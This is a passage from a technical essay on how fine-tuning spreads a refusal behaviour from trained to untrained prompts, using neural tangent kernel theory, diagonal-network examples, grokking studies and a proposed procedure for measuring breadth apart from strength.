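Suppose the training prompt is a bomb request. It has a feature that all dangerous requests share, of size 1, and a private feature for explosives, of size 0.8. Its target score is 1. A ransomware request has the same shared feature and a private feature of its own. The training prompt lacks that private feature, so its weight stays at 0. The score rises by $\beta_s+0.8\,\beta_d$ on the bomb request and by $\beta_s$ on the ransomware request, where $s$ marks the shared feature and $d$ the explosives feature. The breadth over the ransomware request is therefore

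$$B=\frac{\sinh z}{\sinh z+0.8\,\sinh(0.8z)} .$$

When $z$ is small, this equals $1/(1+0.64)$, or 0.61, the value under a fixed kernel. It rises towards 1 as $z$ grows. The table gives the breadth at successive stages of training. The last row swaps the two sizes, so the shared feature has size 0.8 and the private one has size 1.

| Starting scale and feature sizes | Near 0% of target | 1% of target | 10% of target | 100% of target |
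|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha^2=1$, shared feature stronger | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| $\alpha^2=0.001$, shared feature stronger | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| $\alpha^2=0.000001$, shared feature stronger | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| $\alpha^2=0.001$, private feature stronger | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With $\alpha^2=1$, training reaches the target at $z\approx0.3$, where $\sinh$ is still nearly linear. With $\alpha^2=0.001$, it continues to $z\approx6.7$. By then the shared feature has 3.8 times the weight of the private one, up from 1.25 times at the start, a widening that a fixed kernel would not have produced.

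The last row uses the same network, loss and starting scale as the second, but the behaviour narrows to less than half its initial breadth. If the two features are equally strong, the breadth stays at 0.50. So feature learning can widen a behaviour on fixed data, but doesn't always do so. In this network, whether the behaviour widens or narrows depends on which features are strongest in the training prompt, and these may not be the features a developer would want the model to generalise from.

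The loss and the learning rate affect only how quickly $z$ grows, so two runs with the same $\alpha$ pass through the same profiles. With a squared-error loss, $z$ stops growing once the score reaches its target, so all the widening happens while the model is still fitting the training prompt.

Training with the logarithmic loss never reaches a target, so $z$ keeps growing. The breadth then depends on the score divided by $\alpha^2$, and even a network that starts in the lazy regime eventually leaves it.

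*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) also treats the regime as depending on both the starting scale and the training accuracy. With $\alpha^2=1$, the breadth would reach 0.65 when the log-odds of refusing the bomb request had risen by 10, and 0.75 after a rise of 100. If the model refused the request half the time at first, a rise of 10 would bring its refusal rate to 99.995%. The slope of the loss would then be only about 1/22,000, so no practical run would get anywhere near a rise of 100.

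### Sparse and spread-out solutions

When there are fewer training prompts than features, many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues proved which of them the diagonal network reaches. Turning the formula for $\beta_i$ around gives $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)=x_iz$. This is also the condition for $\beta$ to minimise, among all solutions that fit the data, the quantity

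$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(y)=2-\sqrt{4+y^2}+y\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{y}{2}.$$

The result holds for any number of training examples, provided that training with squared error fits them all.

For large $\alpha$, $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the squared $\ell_2$ norm (the sum of the squared weights), and minimising it spreads the weight over many features. For small $\alpha$, it behaves like the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights), and minimising it favours sparse solutions, which use only a few features. In the bomb example, the $\ell_2$ solution gives the shared feature a weight of 0.61 and the private one 0.49. The $\ell_1$ solution gives the shared feature 1 and the private one 0, because the private feature is weaker and would need a weight of 1.25 on its own. If the sizes of the two features are swapped,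 the $\ell_1$ solution uses only the private feature, and the breadth is 0.

Training with a moderately large $\alpha$ gets close to the $\ell_2$ solution, but some problems need an exponentially small $\alpha$ to get close to the sparse $\ell_1$ solution. In the bomb example, a breadth of 0.99 would require $\alpha^2$ to be about $3\times10^{-10}$. Deeper diagonal networks get close to the sparse solution at a much larger $\alpha$.

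A sparse solution generalises well if the truth is sparse. When only $r$ of $D$ features matter, the $\ell_1$ solution needs on the order of $r\log D$ examples, and the $\ell_2$ solution needs on the order of $D$. Woodworth and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 5,000 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, at different starting scales. Every network fitted the training data perfectly. The test error was about 1.4% at scales up to 2 and about 2.4% at scales of 50 and above, where the network did little better than a linear model on random features. The standard starting scale of 1 lay just outside the lazy regime.

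### A second kind of training prompt can reverse the direction

Return to the narrowing case, where the shared feature has size 0.8 and the private one has size 1. Suppose the developer adds a malware request to the training set, with the same shared feature, an equally strong private feature of its own and the same target. Both prompts now push the shared feature, while each private feature gets a push from only one of them. By symmetry the two prompts have the same $z$, so the weights are

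$$\beta_s=2\alpha^2\sinh(1.6z),\qquad \beta_d=2\alpha^2\sinh(z).$$

The shared feature now grows faster. With $\alpha^2=0.001$, the breadth on a request from a third domain rises from 0.56 to 0.92 over training. When training used only one domain, it fell from 0.39 to 0.17.

For $n$ domains, the shared feature dominates if $ns$ is larger than $d$. Under a fixed kernel, adding a second domain would have raised the breadth from 0.39 to 0.56, and further training would not have changed it. Feature learning magnifies the advantage that varied data give to a shared feature, but on uniform data it can magnify the advantage of a private feature.

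### A kernel that changes without changing the profile

It would be convenient if a change in the tangent kernel were enough to show that a behaviour had widened or narrowed. It isn't, as a dense linear network demonstrates. In such a network every hidden unit reads every feature:

$$f(x)=a^{\top}Wx .$$

Start with the output weights $a$ at zero and the matrix $W$ small and isotropic, meaning that $W^{\top}W=\varepsilon^2I$, so that it treats all directions alike. Training on one prompt $x$ changes $W$ only by adding multiples of $x$ to its rows, and changes $a$ only along $Wx$. The combined weight vector $W^{\top}a$ therefore always points along $x$. The change in score on a new prompt $x'$, relative to the change on $x$, is

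$$\frac{x\cdot x'}{x\cdot x}$$

at every moment. For the bomb and ransomware requests in the first example, this is 0.61 from beginning to end.

The kernel equals $(Wx')\cdot(Wx'')+\|a\|^2\,x'\cdot x''$, and during training it grows by a large factor when $\varepsilon$ is tiny. At the start, a prompt's kernel value with itself depends only on its norm. By the end, this value is about twice as large for a prompt in the direction of the training prompt as for one of equal norm at right angles to it. Kernel alignment would detect this change, but the spread from the training prompt to other prompts stays exactly the same.

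The diagonal network has separate parameters for each feature, so training can amplify a strong feature more than a weaker one. In the dense network, training amplifies the whole combination of features in the training prompt, so the ratio between them stays at 1 to 0.8.

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) proves that dense linear networks of any depth that fit their data approach the minimum-$\ell_2$ solution as the scale of their starting weights goes to zero. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) compares this with the $\ell_1$ solution that diagonal networks reach in the same limit. At intermediate scales, according to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), dense networks can be biased towards solutions that no fixed kernel would produce, especially if their layers start out balanced.

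*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of difference between the two regimes in dense single-output networks as a limitation of earlier theories, and uses diagonal networks to study pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It also notes that ReLU networks, a common nonlinear type, favour sparse solutions in the feature-learning regime. The diagonal network is therefore a reasonable guide to some nonlinear networks, although its exact numbers do not carry over.

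### Grokking as delayed widening

The standard example of grokking, or late generalisation, is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of all pairs of numbers, with 97 as the fixed number. Within a million steps it answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs was still close to chance. After roughly ten times as many steps, its accuracy on those pairs suddenly rose to 100%.

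If $U$ is the set of held-out pairs, this behaviour's reach grows late in training on fixed data. This widening is weaker than the spread from bomb requests to ransomware, because the held-out pairs are of the same kind as the training pairs. Most of these experiments use small networks that start from random weights, so claims of late gains in language models would need separate evidence.

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a move from lazy training to feature learning, and give three conditions for it. The leading components of the initial kernel must match the task poorly, so that the first fit generalises badly. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss falls together with training loss. The network must also start in the lazy regime, so that it does not learn useful features immediately.

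Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns the square of its input's component along a single hidden direction. For inputs of $D$ dimensions, the initial kernel is strongly biased towards linear functions, and learning the square with it would take on the order of $D^2$ examples. A network that learns features can learn it from far fewer. Early in training, the network fits the data with linear functions, which the target does not contain, and the test loss rises. Later, its weights align with the hidden direction and the test loss falls.

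Kumar and colleagues varied each condition in turn. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it generalised late, and with 500 it generalised without delay. To vary the match between kernel and task, they replaced the labels with one of the kernel's own components. The network generalised at once on the first component, late on the 70th and never on the 100th. Adding a small part of the final solution to the starting weights also removed the early rise in test loss.

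Kumar and colleagues controlled the third condition through the output factor. They divided the learning rate by the square of the factor to keep the initial speed of fitting the same, so a larger factor delayed only generalisation. In the limit of a very large factor, the network keeps its initial kernel and does not generalise. With a small factor, it learns useful features immediately and the delay disappears. They found the same pattern on images of handwritten digits and on modular addition, where they trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models.

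### A proof, and a case of delayed narrowing

Lyu and colleagues proved that such a transition occurs in a broad class of networks that start with large weights and train with a small amount of weight decay. If the starting scale is $\alpha$ and the strength of the decay is $\lambda$, the transition comes at about

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha .$$

Weight decay shrinks the starting weights by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$. While the weights are large, the network can fit the data with tiny changes in their direction, and it behaves like a classifier with the initial kernel. Once their scale has fallen to about 1, the network moves towards a solution with small weights overall. Raising $\alpha$ or lowering $\lambda$ delays this transition, as both did in the modular addition experiment.

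In one of their examples, feature learning changes the network's outputs on inputs that a fixed kernel cannot affect. The task is to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. At the starting weights, the gradient for a missing entry is at right angles to the gradients for all the known entries, except the one for its mirror image across the diagonal. In the lazy phase, the network therefore fits the known entries and leaves the missing ones at 0. The network took about 10 steps to fit the known entries and about a million to fill in the rest, which required finding the table's simple structure, in which every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column.

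The same theory predicts that late feature learning sometimes does harm. Lyu and colleagues trained diagonal networks on two artificial tasks. In the first, the label depended on only three of 100,000 features, and test accuracy rose to 100% after the transition. In the second, the label depended on a direction spread over many features. The lazy solution suited this task, and the network reached 100% test accuracy early. After the transition, the network moved towards a sparse solution and its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing. They call this "misgrokking". A developer who kept training in the hope of a late gain could therefore lose generalisation that the model already had.

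### What the size of the weights has to do with it

Earlier explanations of grokking relied on a late fall in the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Kumar and colleagues gave two counterexamples. On modular addition and on the squared-direction task, networks trained without weight decay generalised late while their weight norm rose. In their view, large starting weights matter because they make training lazy, and weight decay helps because it keeps changing the kernel. When they tested this in the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay in generalising, and raising the output factor from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

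A falling norm can still be necessary in a particular setting. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied small networks trained on arithmetic tasks with AdamW, which includes weight decay. They predicted the delay from the time the squared norm takes to shrink to a threshold, using a formula with the same logarithmic form as Lyu and colleagues' formula. On 26 runs not used to set the formula's constants, the average error was 17.7%, although the delays differed by a factor of up to 41.

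Truong and colleagues also intervened at the moment when a network had fitted its training data. In six runs they either froze the weight norm or switched off weight decay, and none of these runs later generalised, while all three unaltered runs did. Nine runs is a small sample, but an intervention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across runs. They also found that shrinking the weights was not sufficient, because the weights also had to turn by about 47 degrees from their direction at the time of fitting. In the six altered runs, the weights turned by only about 12 degrees. These results are compatible with the counterexamples from Kumar and colleagues, which used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

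Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us about Learning under Nonstationarity?*, offer a way to connect them. When a network's output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, the effect of a training step depends on its size relative to the weights. They call this ratio the effective learning rate. A smaller weight norm or a larger ordinary learning rate raises it. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, they kept the norm fixed and found that raising the learning rate could bring on grokking at any point in training. The learning rates that did so also made the network's features change faster. This supports the link between feature learning and late generalisation, and suggests that the norm matters partly because it affects the relative size of each step.

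### Does the account hold for transformers?

The main dispute is whether the first phase is really lazy in a transformer trained with AdamW. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, argue that the output factor is a poor control for laziness there. With plain gradient descent and squared error, dividing the learning rate by the square of the factor keeps the steps comparable. AdamW already rescales each step, so the factor largely cancels out. Dividing the learning rate as well makes the steps smaller for large factors. It also weakens the weight decay, because common implementations multiply the decay by the learning rate. Either change alone delays grokking.

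When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate the same for every output factor, the trend reversed, and larger factors led to earlier generalisation. They attribute this to the loss, since multiplying the scores by a larger factor sharpens the output probabilities. They also found that the features near the network's output changed continuously throughout training, with no initial phase in which they stayed fixed. Moving a normalisation step elsewhere in the network also changed the delay considerably.

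These objections apply only to the transformer experiment and don't affect the results for plain gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues had already found that the transformer soon departed from its linearised version but still generalised late, and they concluded that moving from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient for grokking but not necessary. Late generalisation in a transformer is therefore weak evidence that its earlier training was lazy. Stronger evidence would require measuring the tangent kernel during the early phase and checking whether it predicts the model's outputs on held-out inputs.

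## If more kinds of prompt show the behaviour, has its breadth grown?

More kinds of prompt can show a behaviour while its breadth stays the same, because training can raise the behaviour's log-odds on every prompt in fixed proportion. To find out whether the breadth has grown, one has to measure the log-odds, divide them by the strength and compare the result with what a fixed kernel would have produced.

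### How one prompt becomes three

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse bomb requests and tests it on four prompts. Before training, the model has about a 2% probability of refusing each prompt, which is log-odds of −4. The kernel is fixed, and the prompts have similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the training data. Training with amplitude $A$ raises each prompt's log-odds of refusal by $A$ times its similarity. The first prompt is a bomb request with a similarity of 1, so the amplitude is also the strength.

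| Prompt | Response profile | Refusal probability at strength 5 | Refusal probability at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb request (trained) | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Poison request (untrained) | 0.6 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Python process question (untrained) | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Hurricane question (untrained) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The number of prompts that the model refuses more often than not rises from one to three, but the breadth over the three untrained prompts is 0.33 in both columns. A prompt with starting log-odds $z_0$ and a profile value of $r$ reaches a 50% refusal rate when the strength is $-z_0/r$. The count therefore goes up by one at each of the strengths 4, 6.7, 13.3 and 40, as each of the four prompts reaches 50%.

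Averaging the probabilities instead of counting prompts does not solve the problem, because the average over the untrained prompts also rises, from 12% to 67%. It still rises, from 0.17 to 0.67, when divided by the probability on the bomb request.

Researchers had a similar argument about emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring of performance that improves smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which a score grows with the logarithm of a model's scale, but a benchmark records only whether it passes a threshold.

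The scoring method does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to improve at a certain pretraining loss, whether measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous probability-based scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous error score, and results from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters. A sudden rise in the number of prompts that show the behaviour could therefore reflect a real change in breadth, but it is weak evidence of one.

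### What saturation hides

A count can also stay the same while the breadth grows. Suppose that at strength 20 the profile widens from 0.6 to 0.9 on the poison request and from 0.1 to 0.15 on the hurricane question, which raises the breadth from 0.33 to 0.45. The model already refused the poison request almost every time, and its refusal probability on the hurricane question rises only from 12% to 27%, so the count stays at three.

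When a model already refuses the trained prompts almost every time, further strengthening of refusal can look like spread to other prompts. Between strengths of 12 and 20, the log-odds of refusal rise by 8 on the bomb request and by 2.4 on the Python question, the same ratio of 0.3 as before. But the probability of refusal rises from 99.97% to 99.99999% on the bomb request, which nobody would notice in sampled replies, and from 40% to 88% on the Python question. Training can therefore seem to have stopped affecting bomb requests and to be spreading refusal elsewhere.

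### How to measure breadth apart from strength

The following procedure avoids both errors.

1. Before fine-tuning, choose several sets of untrained prompts at graded distances from the training data. For bomb requests, these could be requests about poisons, requests about malware, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and ordinary questions.
2. Record the log-odds of the behaviour on every prompt at the pretrained weights and at many checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training.
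3. At each checkpoint, subtract the starting log-odds and divide by the strength. Calculate the breadth separately for each set, and check the strength separately for each kind of trained prompt, in case the model is learning some kinds more slowly.
4. Plot the breadth against the strength instead of the number of steps, and compare runs at points where their strengths match.
5. Train a linearised version of the model on the same data as a control, and plot its breadth on the same graph.
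6. Repeat the runs with different random seeds to see how much the curves vary by chance.

Comparing runs at matched strength matters because one run may learn faster than another. If a developer doubles the learning rate in a second run and finds more refusals after 1,000 steps, that run may just be further along the same curve.

The closest precedent comes from image classification. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained classifiers and tested them after every epoch (one pass through the data) on an ordinary test set and on sets of shifted images, which differed from the training images. They fitted a line to results from a large collection of other models to predict accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the ordinary ones, with both on a log-odds scale. A model's "effective robustness"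 is how far its accuracy on the shifted images exceeds this prediction.

In pretrained models, effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then declined while accuracy on both kinds of image was still rising, so tracking only accuracy on the shifted images would have missed the decline. By the end of training, effective robustness had disappeared on one shifted version of the ImageNet test set, but some remained on two others. Effective robustness is not quite a measure of breadth, because it is based on accuracy, which counts how many images a model gets right and not how firmly it does so. But Andreassen and colleagues also had to separate a model's reach from its general progress, and they did so with the same kind of matched comparison.

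### The linearised twin

The linearised twin in step 5 starts from the pretrained weights and trains with the same examples, order and optimiser. Because its tangent kernel cannot change, any widening it shows comes from the starting kernel, the data and the training method. It also shows any drift that AdamW or the softmax causes under a fixed kernel, so it is a better baseline than assuming a constant profile.

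Training linearised models is an established technique. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists earlier uses in continual learning, privacy-preserving updates and adapting language models. Geiger and colleagues compared ordinary networks with a frozen-kernel run, and the ordinary networks' test error approached that of the frozen run as the output factor grew.

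The table gives the most likely explanation for each result, with breadth plotted against strength.

| Breadth in the real model | Breadth in the twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant, same level | Training only strengthened the behaviour. |
| Grows | Constant | Changes in the kernel widened the behaviour. |
| Grows | Grows equally | The model learned some training prompts late, and refusal then spread to their neighbours. |
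| Grows | Grows less | Slow learning explains part of the widening, and changes in the kernel explain the rest. |
| Constant | Grows | Changes in the kernel cancelled a widening that a fixed kernel would have produced. |
| Constant | Constant, different level | The kernel changed early, while the strength was still too small to measure. |
| Shrinks | Constant | Training amplified features found only in the trained prompts. |
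| Shrinks | Shrinks equally | The model learned to tell training prompts with different targets apart. |

If breadth grows equally in the real model and the fixed-kernel model, the behaviour has widened, but only towards an endpoint that the kernel determines in advance. Widening that appears only in the real model has no such known limit.

A twin that starts from the pretrained weights does not show when the kernel changed. To find out, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained image classifiers normally up to a chosen time and linearised them from there. The kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs. Linearised training performed as well as full training if it started 15% to 45% of the way through.

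The same method can test whether longer training widens a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour's breadth grows between steps 1,000 and 10,000. If a twin that starts at step 1,000 reproduces the growth, then the growth did not depend on changes in the kernel after that step, though it may have depended on earlier ones.

The comparison can fail for technical reasons. The linearised twin may never fit the data as well as the real model, in which case the two curves overlap only at low strengths. A learning rate that suits the real model may also be too high for the twin. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) describes how a real network can regain stability because its kernel's largest eigenvalue falls when that eigenvalue is too large for the step size. The twin's eigenvalues are fixed, so its training may diverge, in which case both models need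 a smaller learning rate.

### How to measure a change in the kernel directly

The twin shows how changes in the kernel affected the behaviour. Several other measures describe the kernel itself, but each summarises all pairs of prompts in one number, and breadth may depend on only a few pairs.

Take 100 prompts, each with a kernel value of 4 with itself. The bomb request and a ransomware request have a value of 2 with each other, and every other pair has a value of 0. Relative kernel change is

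$$\frac{\|K_t-K_0\|}{\|K_0\|},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared values. Kernel alignment is the cosine between the two tables of values,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_0K_t)}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_t\|}.$$

| Change in the kernel | Relative kernel change | Kernel alignment | Profile at the ransomware request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value doubles | 1.00 | 1.000 | stays at 0.5 |
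| Only the bomb–ransomware value changes, from 2 to 3.2 | 0.04 | 0.999 | rises from 0.5 to 0.8 |

Relative kernel change is large in the case where the kernel grows uniformly and its profile stays the same, and small in the case where the profile widens. Uniform growth is common in practice. Geiger and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that deep in the feature-learning regime the weights mostly keep growing in the direction they have already taken, which enlarges the whole kernel.

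Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) describe a clear example, which they call silent alignment, in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*. They used small starting weights and rescaled the inputs to vary equally in every direction. The kernel turned towards the task while it was still small and the loss had barely fallen, and afterwards it grew only in overall size. In a network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the kernel had turned by about time 50, but the loss did not begin to fall until about time 300. For a two-layer network with a starting scale of 0.1, their simplified model implies that the kernel then grows about a hundredfold. The ratios between its values stay the same, so with one training example the profile would stay constant too. When the inputs were not rescaled, the kernel kept turning while the loss fell.

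**Kernel alignment** averages over all pairs, so it can miss a change in the few pairs that matter. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior* (2022) reports that, on a task involving only a few of the kernel's directions, a centred version of alignment (CKA) stayed almost flat across a wide range of output factors and data-set sizes, even where networks were learning features.

CKA can also fall sharply for unimportant reasons. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of hidden activity and shifted a single input's activity in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can have the same effect, and notes that a score from a finite sample is guaranteed to hold only for the inputs in that sample.

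**Kernel–target alignment** compares the kernel with the correct answers $y$ instead of with the starting kernel. Jiang and colleagues define it as $y^{\top}Ky/(\|y\|^2\|K\|)$. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior*, a close variant clearly detected feature learning that CKA missed. For a spreading behaviour, however, the fine-tuning data give no correct answers on untrained prompts, so the result depends on the answers the experimenter supplies. The measure can also fluctuate, so comparing two isolated checkpoints could mislead. In one network of Jiang and colleagues, it rose by 0.029 over six steps and fell by 0.021 over the next fifteen.

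**The gap between a network and its linearised version** is the difference between their outputs after the same number of training steps. If the network's kernel doubles uniformly, the network learns faster than the linearised version and a gap opens, even though both have the same profile at any given strength.

The distance the weights have moved is a poor proxy for this gap. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* reports on a small language model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews. Removing a weak penalty on distance from the pretrained weights increased that distance from 1.6 to 2.5 units but reduced the gap from 3.4 to 2.8.

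**Comparisons of hidden activity** take less computation because they need no gradients. They are also less complete, since the tangent kernel also depends on how later layers use that activity. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network with strong weight decay and a learning rate near zero. Its accuracy stayed at chance, but the similarity between its starting and final features fell from 1.0 to 0.20. They propose instead comparing the features just before the last layer with the network's outputs, and this measure correctly showed no feature learning in that network.

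Even an accurate measure of feature learning does not measure breadth. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained image classifiers on ten classes with different amounts of feature learning, then tested how well a linear classifier could use the resulting features to recognise 100 other classes. Accuracy on the new classes first rose with the amount of feature learning, then dropped sharply at the highest settings, while accuracy on the original ten continued to improve.

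Breadth is easier to judge from the relevant pairs of prompts, taken one by one. At each checkpoint, a developer can move the weights a tiny distance along the gradient of the log-odds on one trained prompt, record how the log-odds change on every test prompt, and restore the weights. Dividing each change by the change on the trained prompt gives $K_t(x',x)/K_t(x,x)$ without storing the kernel. If this ratio rises for the ransomware request, training on the bomb request now affects the ransomware request more, relative to its effect on the bomb request itself, whatever has happened to the rest of the kernel.

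### Practical difficulties

Many studies of language models use a judge, a second model that labels each sampled reply as showing the behaviour or not. Log-odds estimated from these labels are imprecise when the rate of the behaviour is near 0% or 100%. With 100 replies to a prompt, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.2 if the model refuses half the time, but about 1 if it refuses 1% of the time. At strength 20, the model in the first example would comply with the bomb request about once in nine million replies, so no realistic sample could measure the strength.

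Mistakes by the judge compress the scale further. Suppose it mislabels 1% of replies in each direction. If the true refusal probability on a prompt rises from 0.2% to 1.5%, the true log-odds rise by 2, but the log-odds computed from the judge's labels rise by only 0.7. The error is largest on distant prompts, where the behaviour is rare, and can make a constant profile appear to widen as those prompts become measurable.

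Using the model's own token probabilities avoids the sampling problem. Lu and colleagues' list of refusal phrases works because refusals tend to open in a few standard ways. Harmful advice has no such standard openings, so a judge may be unavoidable. In that case, the developer can compare only checkpoints and prompts with probabilities well away from 0 and 1, and check a sample of the judge's labels by hand.

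Choosing prompts after seeing the results can make noise look like widening. Suppose an experimenter measures the change in profile on 1,000 prompts, with a random error of 0.1 on each, and then reports the ten that widened most. Even if no prompt widened, those ten will show an average rise of about 0.27. Fixing the sets of prompts in advance prevents this. If an unexpected group of prompts stands out, the experimenter can test new prompts of the same kind in a second run.

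The resources needed to compute the kernel depend on how much of it one wants. Lin (2025) calculates in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that, for 1,000 inputs and a model with 100 million parameters and 100 possible outputs, the gradients alone would fill 40,000 gigabytes. Lin instead used an iterative method that finds the kernel's leading components without storing the gradients or the kernel, and applied it to a language model with 270 million parameters. But the leading components may not include the ones that connect a particular pair of prompts.

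If fine-tuning changes only a few parameters, the kernel takes much less computation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* computed it for 32 examples and about 37,000 LoRA parameters. On a large set of restaurant and business reviews, this took 245 seconds, while the fine-tuning itself took nearly 13 hours. A kernel on so few examples can describe a task in general, but a study of breadth would need to choose the examples from the prompt sets of interest.

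### Is the count what matters in practice?

One could object that this distinction doesn't matter to users, who never see log-odds. If a model has begun to refuse questions about Python, users are worse off whether or not its response profile widened, and the number of questions it refuses measures the harm directly.

The objection is right if the aim is to describe a model as it is now. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which introduced effective robustness in image classification, also notes that a gain on this measure alone does not make a method useful, and that the method should improve plain accuracy on the shifted images as well. A study of breadth should likewise report refusal rates alongside the response profile.

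The two measures have different implications for further training. In the first example, the profile is fixed, so a developer who measures it at strength 5 can predict that the model will refuse the Python question 50% of the time at strength 13.3. If the developer stopped training at strength 8, the model would refuse the bomb request 98% of the time and the Python question 17% of the time. At strength 20, it would refuse the Python question 88% of the time.

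The model would not refuse the hurricane question half the time until strength 40. With plain gradient descent on the logarithmic loss, going from strength 20 to strength 40 would take about 500 million times as many steps as all the training before it, although an optimiser such as Adam could need far fewer. But if changes in the kernel raised the profile at the hurricane question from 0.1 to 0.2, the model would refuse it half the time at strength 20. At strength 5, the count would be one with or without that change.

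## Is the fine-tuning of language models lazy?

Fine-tuning is close to lazy when a language model trains briefly on a task it can already nearly do, but it is much less lazy on some other tasks. The direct measurements come mostly from short runs and from inputs like the training data.

A common objection is that fine-tuning cannot be lazy. A lazy network learns no features, whereas pretraining is useful because the model learns features it can reuse. On this view, the tangent kernel cannot explain why a pretrained model learns a new task from a few dozen examples.

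The objection is sound for a kernel computed at random weights, but one can compute the kernel at any weights, including the pretrained ones, where the features already exist. A bomb request and a ransomware request may have similar gradients there because of what the model learned in pretraining. Malladi and colleagues accept that pretraining is not lazy and ask only whether fine-tuning is. They took the idea of using the pretrained kernel from Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, who tried it on image classifiers in 2022 and found that, on several tasks, kernel regression came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning.

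### Kernel behaviour and a kernel for Adam

In symbols, the two conditions of Malladi and colleagues for kernel behaviour are that, at every step $t$ and for any input $x$,

$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}),\qquad \nabla f(x;\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_0).$$

They call the first linearisation and the second fixed features. Any small enough step satisfies the first, so the second matters more for breadth.

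Most developers fine-tune with Adam or a variant of it, so the plain kernel is not quite the right one. Early in training, with a small learning rate, a parameter's gradient has hardly changed since the start. Dividing it by a running measure of its past size then leaves little more than its sign, and every parameter moves by about the same amount. For training on one example at a time, Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel that describes such steps:

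$$K_{\text{sign}}(x',x)=\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\bigr).$$

With one training example and fixed gradients, the response profile again stays constant throughout training, at $K_{\text{sign}}(x',x)/K_{\text{sign}}(x,x)$, but this value can differ greatly from the one under plain gradient descent. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the refusal score is (2, 0.1) on a bomb request and (0.2, 2) on a ransomware request. If the model is trained on the bomb request, plain gradient descent mostly moves the first parameter, and the profile at the ransomware request is 0.15. Sign-based steps move both parameters equally, and the profile is 1.05. The choice of optimiser can therefore change how far a behaviour spreads.

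In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, replacing Adam with pure sign-based steps gave similar accuracy. This supports the approximation for short runs, but it is less secure for long ones. They cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general, for instance late in training with large batches. When a batch has several examples, the sign of the summed gradient is not the sum of the signs, so the examples' effects no longer add up.

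### Fourteen tasks

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, using five random training sets of each size. A prompt turned each task into filling a blank. For example, the prompt added "It was" and a blank after a film review, and the answer was whichever of "great" and "terrible" had the higher score.

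Fine-tuning on a task with two classes ran for up to 1,024 steps with 16 examples per class and up to 4,096 steps with 64. Because the data sets were tiny, this meant 64 to 256 passes over the data, depending on the batch size. Malladi and colleagues then kept the best of eight checkpoints.

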